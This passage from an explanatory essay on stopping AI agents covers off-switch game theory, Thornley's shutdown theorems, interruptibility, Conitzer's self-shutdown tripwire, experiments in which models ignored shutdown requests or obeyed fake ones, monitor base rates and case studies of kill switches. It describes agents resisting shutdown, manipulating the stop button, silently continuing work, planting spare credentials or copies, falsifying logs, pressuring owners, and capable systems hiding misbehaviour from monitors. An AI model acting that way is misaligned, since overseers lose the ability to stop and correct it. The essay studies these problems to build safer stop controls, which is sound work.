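- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. She knows what the action is worth to her, so she allows it if *u* is positive and otherwise switches the agent off. This is worth *u* or 0, whichever is larger, written max(*u*, 0).

The agent has to choose before it knows *u*, so it compares averages, written E. Without her, the best it can do is the larger of E[*u*] and 0. What it gains by deferring to her is therefore:

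E[max(*u*, 0)] − max(E[*u*], 0)

The agent's incentive to let a reliable person switch it off is never negative, because she blocks only the actions that would harm her. The incentive is positive whenever the agent thinks its action could either help or harm her.

Suppose a supplier is selling 200 tins of varnish at half price. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the owner would want them (+10) and a 40% chance that she has nowhere to put them (−10). Ordering at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. She would refuse the order in the bad case if asked, so leaving the decision to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is 4 more than ordering at once.

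Now suppose that she makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, whether the order is good or bad. Asking her is then worth:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

If she errs 10% of the time, asking her is worth 5, which is still much better than the 2 the agent gets by ordering without asking. The two options are equal at an error rate of 40%, and above that the agent does better not to ask.

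### What happens when the agent is confident

The more certain the agent is, the less human error it takes to remove its reason to ask.

| Agent's confidence that the order is good | Value of ordering at once | Value of asking a reliable owner | Error rate above which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
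| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

When the stakes are equal, an agent that thinks the order is probably good should ask only if the owner is wrong less often than the agent. A completely certain agent gains nothing by asking an owner who is never wrong, and loses by asking one who sometimes is. Not asking is dangerous if the agent is certain and wrong, but it can also be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

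Real reviewers often make mistakes. If the owner performed like Hossain and colleagues' volunteers with the short prompt, who approved 92% of good orders and 55% of bad ones, the agent would stop gaining from her advice once it was about 85% sure an order was good. Higher stakes would raise that threshold, to about 98% if the loss from a bad order were 100 instead of 10.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for an agent whose estimate of *u* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². Its gain from deferring is:

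*σ*² × E[*π*′(*u*)] − |*μ*| × P(C)

Here *π*(*u*) is the probability that the person allows an action worth *u*, and *π*′ is how steeply that probability rises with *u*. P(C) is the chance that she overrules the agent's best guess. The first part is large when the agent is unsure and her decisions closely follow what is good for her. The second part is what the agent would lose if the stops came at random. If she presses the switch without considering the action, *π*′ is zero and only the second part remains.

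A developer can't solve the problem by making the agent doubt everything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that an overly uncertain agent is too inefficient to be useful. In the workshop, it would ask the foreman about every tin of glue. Approval fatigue would make him less reliable, which would give the agent less reason to ask him.

The game leaves out several things that matter in practice. The agent can get information only from the person at the switch, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines cases in which each side knows things the other doesn't. Giving either side more information can either increase or reduce the agent's deference. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026),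 Carey showed that an agent with wrong initial assumptions about a person's values or rationality can resist correction even within this framework.

Training methods may make people's judgement look worse than it is. Developers often ask people to choose the better of two answers, with no option to say that the two can't be compared. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) examines the effect. Suppose the owner has to choose repeatedly between a cheap varnish and one with fewer fumes, and picks one on Monday and the other on Tuesday because she can't compare them. An agent that expects consistent answers will treat her as unreliable and find less reason to defer to her, even though she isn't being careless.

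The most serious difficulty is the assumption that the agent's goal is to do what is best for the person. Developers can't yet confirm that a trained model has this goal, and without it the calculation gives the agent no reason to wait.

### Learning from interruptions

An agent that learns from experience can also learn to avoid being stopped, even if its developer has given it the right goal. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, somebody has to shut it down and bring it in, so it gets no reward. The average reward for carrying is therefore only 0.5, even if we ignore the walk. The robot learns to stay inside and sort, although its owner still wants the boxes outside brought in.

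Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't have this effect in the long run. It should end up behaving as well as if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on how it learns. Two standard methods both keep a running estimate, Q, of how much reward will follow each action in each situation. After every step they update the estimate towards a target:

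- **Q-learning:** the reward just received + *γ* × Q for the best available next action
- **Sarsa:** the reward just received + *γ* × Q for the next action actually taken

When a person interrupts the agent, the person forces its next action. Sarsa includes that action in its estimates, so it learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Q-learning uses the action it would have chosen itself, so the interruption leaves no lasting bias. Orseau and Armstrong show that Sarsa becomes safe if it is changed slightly to update on the action it would have chosen. Both results require the agent to keep exploring, so some stop signals must have no effect early in training, though nearly all of them take effect later.

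"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open whether its approach works for policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. This is now a large gap, because most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy search. A language model can also read that its owner plans to switch it off, and reason about that plan, even if it has never been interrupted before.

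An agent that ignores future interruptions may not prepare for scheduled ones. If the owner shuts the workshop's agent down at 2 a.m. every day, she would like it to have finished its records by then, but an agent that ignores the coming shutdown might start moving the stock list at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled stops may need a completely different solution.

### Thornley's shutdown theorems

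In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) sets decision theorists the engineering puzzle of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that suggest these requirements are hard to combine.

The first concerns an agent that can influence whether somebody presses the button. Suppose the workshop's agent values staying on at 50 and being off at 20, and there is a 50% chance the owner will press the button tonight. The agent can lower that chance to 10%, leave it unchanged, or raise it to 90%.

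| What the agent does | Chance of a press | Average value if it prefers to stay on | Average value if it prefers to be off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents | 10% | 47 | 23 |
| Leaves the button alone | 50% | 35 | 35 |
| Causes | 90% | 23 | 47 |

The last column swaps the two values, so that being off is worth 50. In either case the agent does best by interfering, and it leaves the button alone only if on and off are worth exactly the same. Thornley's proof covers any agent that meets six conditions, including that it plans ahead, ranks its options consistently, and cares about interfering with the button only because of the consequences.

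The second theorem implies that an exact tie is unlikely. As Benavoli and colleagues summarise it, an agent that can tell good outcomes from bad ones well enough to be useful will often prefer one state of the button to the other.

The third is about patience. According to the abstract of *The Shutdown Problem*, another version of the paper, a more patient agent will give up more to manipulate the button. In the example, preventing the button from being pressed is worth 12 more than leaving it alone. Suppose the agent has to give up 5 today to prevent the press, and the benefit arrives in ten days. If the agent discounts the benefit by 10% for each day of delay, it values the benefit at 4.2 today and leaves the button alone, but if it discounts by only 1% a day, it values the benefit at 10.9 and interferes. Patience also makes an agent good at long projects, so developers have a commercial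 reason to want more of it.

Thorstad's main reply is that the theorem describes an agent before anyone asks it to stop. His dog would rather eat whatever it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. In the same way, a request to stop gives an agent new information. If the owner tells the agent to shut down, it could infer that she has seen something it missed, and lower the value it assigns to staying on from 50 to −100. An agent that respects people's wishes might also treat ignoring a request as bad in itself, which would violate the last condition above.

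Thorstad fairly criticises the step from the theorem to the conclusion that people couldn't stop an agent that was about to cause a catastrophe. The criticism is less reassuring about ordinary agents. Like the off-switch game, it relies on the agent trusting the person's judgement and caring what she wants. An agent may also interfere with the button long before anybody makes a request.

### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

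Thornley's remedy is an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length. Whether the workshop's agent is going to run for two days or five, it makes that time as productive as possible. But it has no preference between two days and five, so it has no reason to give up anything to change how long it runs.

A missing preference is different from a tie. If the agent valued both options equally, one extra point for the five-day option would make it the better one, but an agent that lacks a preference would still lack one after the point was added.

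Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad describes, trained simple agents this way in grid games. The agents collected coins and could press a button to delay their own shutdown. Training rewarded them for choosing at random between the possible game lengths and for collecting coins efficiently within each length. They learned to do both almost perfectly.

Thorstad objects that neutrality makes an agent perform worse, a loss researchers call a safety tax. Suppose an agent can reach one coin in a two-move game, but pressing the delay button gives it three more moves, enough to reach 100 coins. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects 100. The neutral agent presses it only half the time, so it averages 50.5, and the loss grows with the number of coins.

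An agent that is neutral about when it is switched off might not renew the rental on its own server. That loss of usefulness may be acceptable where people already decide how long the agent runs, as in a workshop whose owner can renew the rental herself. It would be harder to accept in an agent that manages a project for a year and has to keep its own systems running. The evidence on neutral agents also comes from small games, which are very different from the tasks of a language model with a payment card.

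### Ranking the stop command above everything else

Benavoli and colleagues propose making obedience to a stop command count for more than any amount of useful work. They show that giving the agent a bonus for obeying does not achieve this. If obeying is worth 100 and each completed order is worth 10, an agent that could complete eleven more orders by ignoring the command would score 110 for disobeying and 100 for obeying. A larger bonus only raises the number of orders needed to outweigh it. An infinite bonus makes every obedient plan infinitely valuable, so the agent can no longer tell a good one from a bad one.

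In their solution, the agent first compares plans by whether they obey the latest command, and considers the value of the work only to break ties. No amount of valuable work can then outweigh a command to stop. Shutting itself down also counts as disobedience if the owner wants the agent to keep running.

Absolute priorities are hard to apply when consequences are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that an agent with an absolute ban on killing might refuse to drive at all, because every journey carries a small risk of a fatal accident. They think a stop command is easier to handle, since its meaning is fairly clear and people can prepare for its effects, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. Even so, an agent that counted a missed command as disobedience might spend all day checking for messages to slightly reduce the risk of missing one, and never do its assigned task.

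Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that how to build this ranking into a real model is an open question. Learning it from examples of people's choices is unreliable. If the examples don't record whether the person had asked for a stop, the agent will learn to favour being on or being off, whichever was more common. A perfectly obedient agent would also obey forged commands unless it could check who sent them.

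### Making shutdown the goal

Conitzer's design gives the AI system shutdown as its main goal and useful work as its second. It has two layers of containment, with an off switch between them. The inner layer is deliberately weak, so that a system with any dangerous ability would get through it, reach the switch and turn itself off. The outer layer is as strong as possible. A system without dangerous abilities can't reach the switch, so the best it can do is help people.

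For example, developers worried about a system gaining unrestricted access to the internet could set up a public website that shuts the system down as soon as it visits, and tell the system about the site. If the system ever gained that access, it would visit the site to switch itself off.

Conitzer is frank about how much has to go right. He gives an informal proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous system, but it needs four assumptions:

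1. For every dangerous level of ability, a lower level is enough to get through the inner layer.
2. Developers test a system in between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
3. That system goes straight to the switch and presses it.
4. The developers then stop building stronger systems.

The fourth assumption is probably the weakest. A company whose expensive new model keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner layer and try again, and after enough attempts the valve no longer protects anybody. The first assumption is also demanding, because developers would have to anticipate every dangerous ability.

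Other problems would arise even with careful developers. The system might waste time looking for the switch. People might come to depend on it and then lose it suddenly when it got itself switched off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes agents that simply seek shutdown as fairly safe but not very useful. The system might also behave badly in order to be switched off. If the workshop's agent learned that the owner switches it off whenever it buys too much varnish, it would have a reason to order 600 tins.

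Conitzer offers the valve as an addition to other methods. That role is sensible because the second goal must still be safe in every case where the system never reaches the switch.

### How often models resist

Most of this theory describes idealised agents, so experiments on real models are a useful check. Thorstad reports that Schlatter and colleagues (2026) found that the three most capable of 13 models resisted shutdown in 88–95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% or less in two of the three, but only to 72% in the third.

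The models may have been protecting themselves, or their instructions may have been ambiguous and they gave priority to finishing the task. Thorstad reports that when researchers at Google DeepMind clarified the instructions, resistance disappeared in the three leading models they tested. That supports the second interpretation, at least for those models. The result is only partly comforting, because somebody stopping an agent in a hurry may not word the instruction carefully.

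In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found much lower rates of non-compliance in more ordinary conditions. In 63,000 tests, they inserted stop requests into records of software work and observed how seven recent models responded. The requests resembled real interruptions, such as a cancelled task or an emergency elsewhere in the company, and the models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

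The signature check made a large difference. The table gives results for the command-line tasks, including a smaller set of tests without the check. The last column shows how often each model wrongly stopped when the researchers hid a fake request in the data it was reading.

| Model | Ignored a real request, with signature check | Ignored a real request, without the check | Obeyed a fake request, without the check |
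|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model that can't check whether a request is real will ignore some real requests if it is cautious and obey fake ones if it is compliant. Fable 5 ignored 23% of unsigned requests and no signed ones, so most of its apparent resistance was probably reasonable suspicion of unverified text. Munirathinam's agents also had no signature to check, which may help explain why so few of them obeyed a halt notice.

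Suspicion doesn't explain every failure. In the developer sessions, 61% of failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine, though these made up less than 1% of all responses in those sessions. Some models wrote that they wanted to finish or submit their work. When Kimi K3 was ordered to stop because its token budget was nearly gone, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". That looks more like eagerness to complete the task than a wish to survive, but a model's stated reason may not be the real cause. On the programming tasks, about half the failures came with no stated reason.

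Most failures on the two sets of tasks were also silent. The models issued the next command without refusing or asking for a delay, so an operator who watched only for refusals would miss these failures.

These rates may underestimate how often an agent with more to lose would ignore a stop request. The models were continuing from a recorded history, and some may have recognised the tests as tests. Even a low rate matters when many agents are running. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1.4% chance of ignoring a stop request, about 17 would carry on.

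### Stops that don't need the agent's consent

Perez concludes that engineers have made real progress on resistance but have no robust solution. That is one more reason to keep the stop outside the model. The example used for Thornley's first theorem helps to show what such a stop has to achieve. What the agent gains by preventing a press is:

(reduction in the chance of a press) × (value of staying on − value of being off)

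With the numbers above, the agent gains 0.4 × 30 = 12 by making a press less likely. Putting the switch out of the agent's reach reduces the first factor. If the owner controls the switch from an account the agent can't use, and the agent can lower the chance of a press by only one percentage point, the gain falls to 0.3. A gentler stop reduces the second factor. If the owner pauses the agent with its work saved and resumes it the next day, being off might be worth 48 instead of 20, and pausing alone would reduce the gain to 0.8. Combining the two reduces it to 0.02. This is a reason to use pauses for routine problems and keep deletion for serious ones, provided the agent can expect the owner to do so.

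An agent's preferences still matter before the stop, because an agent with a reason to stay on could create spare credentials, start a copy elsewhere or falsify its logs weeks in advance, as in the Brown University scenario. Revoking its main login would then work as designed but leave the agent running. The owner therefore has to restrict the agent's actions from the first day. She should also block its purchases and outside connections before she asks it to finish its records, because it could infer from the request that a stop is coming.

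A kill switch can also fail because its owner chooses not to use it. Conitzer notes that people may be tempted to keep a system running for its benefits even when they ought to stop it. An agent that can't touch the switch may still be able to persuade the owner not to use it, perhaps by truthfully pointing out how much work would be left undone. Requiring permission to run doesn't avoid this problem, because an agent that needs a new licence every day has a daily reason to influence whoever issues it.

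Corrigibility would still be worth having because it is the only one of these controls that is copied along with the weights. An owner can't revoke the credentials of a copy she can't find, but she wouldn't have to find a copy that looked for signed stop notices and obeyed them. Today's models are nowhere near that dependable, and Lee and colleagues found that their halting texts worked only some of the time. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to ignore such notices, so the copies that most need to be stopped may be the least likely to comply.

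## Deciding when to stop, and what a stop costs

Even when an agent can't interfere with its stop control, someone still has to use it in time. That person usually has incomplete evidence, and the stop itself may do damage.

### Four steps against the clock

A stop takes four steps. First, a person or a piece of software detects a problem. Then a person or a rule decides to stop, and the stop takes effect. Finally, somebody verifies that the activity has ended, because if the first attempt failed there has to be time for another. To prevent serious harm, the steps together must take less time than the harm does:

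detection + decision + execution + verification < time to serious harm

Suppose the workshop's agent starts placing a $600 order every 20 seconds, and the workshop can't survive losing $18,000. The agent will spend that much in ten minutes.

| Step | Foreman has to phone the owner | Foreman can pause purchasing himself | Software allows five orders an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
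| Decide | 3 minutes | 30 seconds | None |
| Execute | 1 minute | 1 minute | None |
| Verify | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Total | 9 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Spent before the stop takes effect | $14,400 | $9,600 | $3,000 |

The phone call leaves one minute to spare, and the owner could lose that minute if she doesn't hear her phone. The software limit is by far the fastest, but it would also interrupt a morning when the workshop really needed six orders.

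Detection can take far longer than the other steps. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

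An approval gate on web forms could have prevented that tip, but a kill switch could not, because the model needed only a moment to send it. Faster detection would still have let Anthropic warn the police before a detective spent time on the tip, and check whether the same exercise had sent false reports to anyone else.

If the steps can't be made fast enough, the alternative is to delay the harm. Perez suggests requiring a delay between an agent's instruction and its irreversible effect. A bank could hold a transfer before settling it, or a program could keep deleted files recoverable. His example is an agent that sells its owner's investments faster than she can read the confirmations. He would limit delays to actions that could do enough harm to justify them, and make exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous. If the workshop's suppliers held every order from the agent for an hour,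 the owner would have an hour to cancel instead of ten minutes.

Early warnings also help, but only if something can act on them in time. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps in advance. If each step takes an agent ten seconds, software has 30 to 40 seconds to respond, which is ample, but a telephone call would take too long. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a detector for its model tests that blocks an attempted escape before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

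Whoever raises the alarm also needs to know that it worked. Perez recounts that in 2013 an electrical fault filled a London Underground carriage with smoke at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and couldn't open the doors. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out of the ends of the carriages onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers. Ten years later, around 100 people climbed out of a train at Clapham Common in similar circumstances. A worker who presses "pause" and sees nothing happen may likewise start unplugging things.

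### When a stop is worth its cost

A simple rule for deciding is to stop when the probability that stopping will avert the harm, multiplied by the size of the harm, is greater than the cost of stopping. The lowest probability that justifies a stop is therefore:

cost of stopping ÷ size of the harm

If $100 million is at stake and a stop costs $2 million, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of losing the $100 million is above 2%. At a probability of 3%, stopping is the right decision even though it will prove unnecessary 97 times in 100. Insisting on being fairly sure before stopping sets far too high a standard for a case like this.

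The probability that a shutdown prevents harm is the chance that the danger is real multiplied by the chance that the shutdown would stop it. If there is a 10% chance that an agent is attacking a hospital, but copies elsewhere mean that a shutdown has only a 15% chance of ending the attack, the combined probability is 1.5%. At that probability, the $2 million shutdown is not worth making on its own.

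Cheaper stops need much less evidence. The costs below are illustrative, and the harm is $100 million in each case.

| Stop | Cost | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one session | $100 | 0.0001% |
| Suspend one customer's agents for an hour | $20,000 | 0.02% |
| Take the whole service down for a day | $2 million | 2% |
| Cut the power to a shared data centre | $30 million | 30% |

This is a good reason to follow Feldgoise and colleagues' advice to look for the least disruptive measure that will end the incident. But a narrow measure that probably won't end it is a poor choice if trying it uses up the time needed for a broader one.

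Often the choice is between stopping now and investigating first. Suppose a stop costs $2 million, the harm would cost $100 million, and there is a 5% chance that the danger is real. An investigation would settle the question in an hour, but if the danger is real, there is a 20% chance that the harm happens during that hour. Waiting then costs an average of $1 million in harm (0.05 × 0.2 × $100 million), plus $100,000 for the one case in 20 in which the stop proves necessary. The total of $1.1 million is less than the cost of stopping at once, so it is better to investigate first. If the chance of harm within the hour is 50% instead, waiting costs $2.6 million, and it is better to stop before investigating.

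The calculation also depends on who pays. If the company running the agent would bear the full $2 million cost of the stop but only $10 million of the $100 million harm, with the rest falling on other people, its threshold would be 20%, compared with 2% for society as a whole. A regulator may be too quick to stop the agent if the public would blame it for a disaster but the company would pay for an unnecessary shutdown.

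Nobody will know these probabilities precisely, especially in the first hour of an incident. Rough figures agreed beforehand still help because they let a duty engineer act on a 5% suspicion without arguing about whether 5% is enough.

### One real danger in 106 alarms

Most people making this decision will be responding to an alarm, and a good monitor can still be wrong nearly every time it raises one. Suppose one session in 10,000 is dangerous. A monitor detects 95% of the dangerous sessions and raises a false alarm in 1% of the harmless ones. In a million sessions, the results are:

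| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 95 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, so an alarm means a 0.9% chance of danger. That is below the 2% threshold for a $2 million shutdown but far above the threshold for pausing one session.

Making the monitor more sensitive would hardly help. If it caught all 100 dangerous sessions, the chance that an alarm was real would rise only to 1%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that chance to about 9%.

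A second check can help even more. Suppose the company pauses every session that sets off an alarm, then runs a different monitor with the same accuracy. If the two monitors' errors are independent, the second confirms about 90 of the real alarms and 100 of the false ones, so a confirmed alarm has a 47% chance of being real. However, the decision takes longer, and the two monitors together miss about ten dangerous sessions instead of five. The improvement will also be smaller if both monitors make the same mistakes, which is likely if one company trained them on the same data.

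Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms at a large AI company. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would have flagged about 4.8 million of those transcripts. A configuration error had connected tests built by an outside partner to the internet, while the instructions told the models they were in a simulation. Because the models hadn't broken out, a monitor that looked only for escape attempts might have found nothing. Anthropic reports that in some cases the models tried to stop the task, which a monitor could look for.

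Frequent false alarms wear people down, as approval prompts do, and make the next alarm easier to explain away. In November 2014, alarms at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, began to indicate high pressure. The plant had a long-standing problem with condensate, mostly water, building up in its vent pipes. Perez recounts that the operators blamed the condensate, but the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical. Its release killed four workers. OpenAI's staff likewise attributed suspicious activity to a known test two weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

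A long period without alarms may not be reassuring either. Perez points out that a more capable system is better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, and may limit itself to misbehaviour they would miss. Recorded incidents would then become rarer while the danger grew.

### How often people stop a harmful AI system

The best evidence on what happens in practice comes from Perez, who studied reports of the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI. He used 80 incidents to develop his questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. The questions were whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been possible.

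The models' answers matched in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, and in 60% on whether a stop was possible. Perez settled some of the disagreements himself and used fixed rules for others. He resolved the rest against his own argument. He registered this procedure before applying it to the full set, although he had already looked at the disagreements in a sample of 200.

He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213. In 972 of them, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stopped for the following reasons:

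| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud company | 34 |
| A technical switch built into the system | 32 |

Only 13% of the stops, and fewer than 3% of all the incidents, involved the kind of kill switch most people imagine. A more typical stop was Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts.

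Perez then looked at why the 972 systems had kept going. He classified none of them as impossible to stop. In 340 cases a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632 a stop was possible but absent. The legal or institutional authority to stop the system was missing in 506 of those cases, and the technology was missing in 126.

The pattern reverses for agentic systems, among which Perez counts self-driving cars and patrolling robots as well as software agents.

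| Kind of system | Incidents | Share stopped | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 23% | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 32% | 5 | 30 |

Physical harms show the same reversal, since authority was missing in 13 cases and technology was missing in 51. People also stopped agentic systems more often than other systems. Perez can't tell whether this is because people are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous.

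These results have several limitations, most of which Perez acknowledges. The database contains only reported incidents, and a stop that prevents harm is less likely to make the news, so the 80% figure describes the database and not AI systems in general. He also doesn't count a withdrawal as a stop if it comes after the harm is complete. For example, he records no stop for a security robot that bumped into a small child in a Californian shopping centre and continued its patrol, even though the centre took its robots out of service within days. This rule is hard to apply consistently, because he does count Uber's decision to suspend its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian.

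The finding about missing authority depends heavily on one of his rules. The rule automatically counts deepfakes and other AI-generated content that people spread through platforms as a legal gap, on the grounds that the main thing missing is a duty to take the material down. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases where authority was missing. Without those cases, the lead is much narrower, with authority missing in 175 cases and technology in 126. The models' answers also differed in 273 of the 972 cases on whether a stop was available. If an operator could switch off its own system but nobody could compel it to, either answer fits.

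Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the two models had agreed and changed five of them. He had chosen hard cases, so the overall error rate is probably lower, but the changes show that two models can make the same mistake.

The evidence on agents like the workshop's is thin. Of the 30 agentic cases that lacked the technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. The data end before the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system resisting a stop. One was a driverless Cruise taxi that pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022, and the other was the chatbot Grok, which kept bringing up the same political subject after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither much resembles the calculating agents in the shutdown theorems. The study supports the more modest conclusion that people shouldn't assume an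 autonomous system has a working stop merely because somebody has the authority to order one.

### Stops that nobody uses

In the 340 cases in which a stop was available, better technology would not have been enough. Simpler machines show how this can happen.

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that people passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* reports that the transit authority then reminded the public that anyone can press the red button to stop an escalator in an emergency.

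In July the same escalator caught another passenger's clothing. The television station WHDH (2026) reported that this time the person ahead pressed the button, and the passenger escaped with a hand injury. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. The authority's safety campaign may have helped, but one accident is not enough evidence to tell.

Training doesn't guarantee that people will stop when they should, either. When an aircraft comes in to land too fast, too high or otherwise out of position, the rules require the pilot to abandon the landing and climb away (a go-around). Pilots do this in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to the Flight Safety Foundation research that Perez cites. Most of the landings they continue presumably end well, and crews learn from each one that carrying on is fine. The industry has responded with automatic warnings that are hard to ignore.

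Similar habits could develop around an agent. If the foreman has watched it recover from a dozen strange orders, he will probably let the next one go through. The owner can make this less likely by writing the conditions for a pause in advance, such as any order for more than 50 tins, and having the software apply them. She should also tell her employees that she won't blame them for an unnecessary pause. California went further after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. It gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, and it gave the operator in charge of a unit the authority to order one.

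Sometimes the person who sees the danger can't use the control. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child, who has no account and doesn't know how the system works. He proposes that equipment controlled by an agent should have a marked manual switch that anyone can use without a password.

Making a stop easy to use also makes misuse more likely. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make people fall. It put up prominent signs only after a passenger's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them. The British train company Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Such delays are minor compared with a death, but misuse could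 do more harm if one press of the button took a hospital's records offline.

### Stopping what other people depend on

Stopping a system becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on it. In the agent's first month, the workshop's owner can switch it off and go back to ordering glue by telephone. Two years later, the employee who knew the suppliers has retired, the price lists exist only in the agent's files, and a day without it might cost $2,000 in idle labour. The owner now needs a stronger reason to switch the agent off, even though nobody decided to make it harder to stop.

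When an agent disrupts an essential service, the damage can continue after the agent is stopped. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity to its own computing and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. The plants take days to recover after the agent is halted. At least the dependence on desalination is realistic. In early September 2026, a bloom of bacteria in the sea shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity, with no AI involved.

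A broad stop can also do lasting economic damage. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, two drilling companies later went bankrupt, and a legal study that Perez cites estimates that the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs. The effects of the halt are hard to separate from those of the spill, but companies that had moved their rigs had little reason to return as soon as the halt ended. Customers of an AI service may behave the same way. The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026, which lasted up to 19 days, gave every business that used them a reason to arrange a second supplier.

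The person deciding whether to stop an AI system is under pressure not to act. An outage is immediately visible, and identifiable people complain about it. If the stop prevents a disaster, the person who ordered it may never be able to prove that the disaster would have happened. A manager who expects to be held responsible for a $2 million outage, but not for a 3% chance of a much larger loss, will be inclined to wait for more evidence.

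Continuity plans reduce this pressure by making a stop cheaper. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt everyday work around the world and that organisations need a plan for one. Suppose stopping a hospital group's scheduling agent costs $2 million because nobody can admit patients without it, and a tested paper system would cut that to $200,000. With $100 million at stake, the paper system lowers the threshold for stopping from 2% to 0.2%. An alarm from the monitor described earlier has a 0.9% chance of being real, so it would justify a stop only if the paper system were in place.

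Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities be required to keep a defined minimum service running during an AI stoppage, enough to decide which patients need treatment first, authorise payments or maintain the water supply. Existing American continuity rules cover emergencies and recovery, but he finds none that requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI.

A backup must also be independent of whatever has been stopped. A second scheduling agent that runs on the same company's model would fail at the same moment as the first. Perez also recommends that the organisation copy essential records to a place the agent can't reach, and test that it can restore them. For the same reason, he says, the authority that orders the stop needs to be able to work without the system it is about to switch off.

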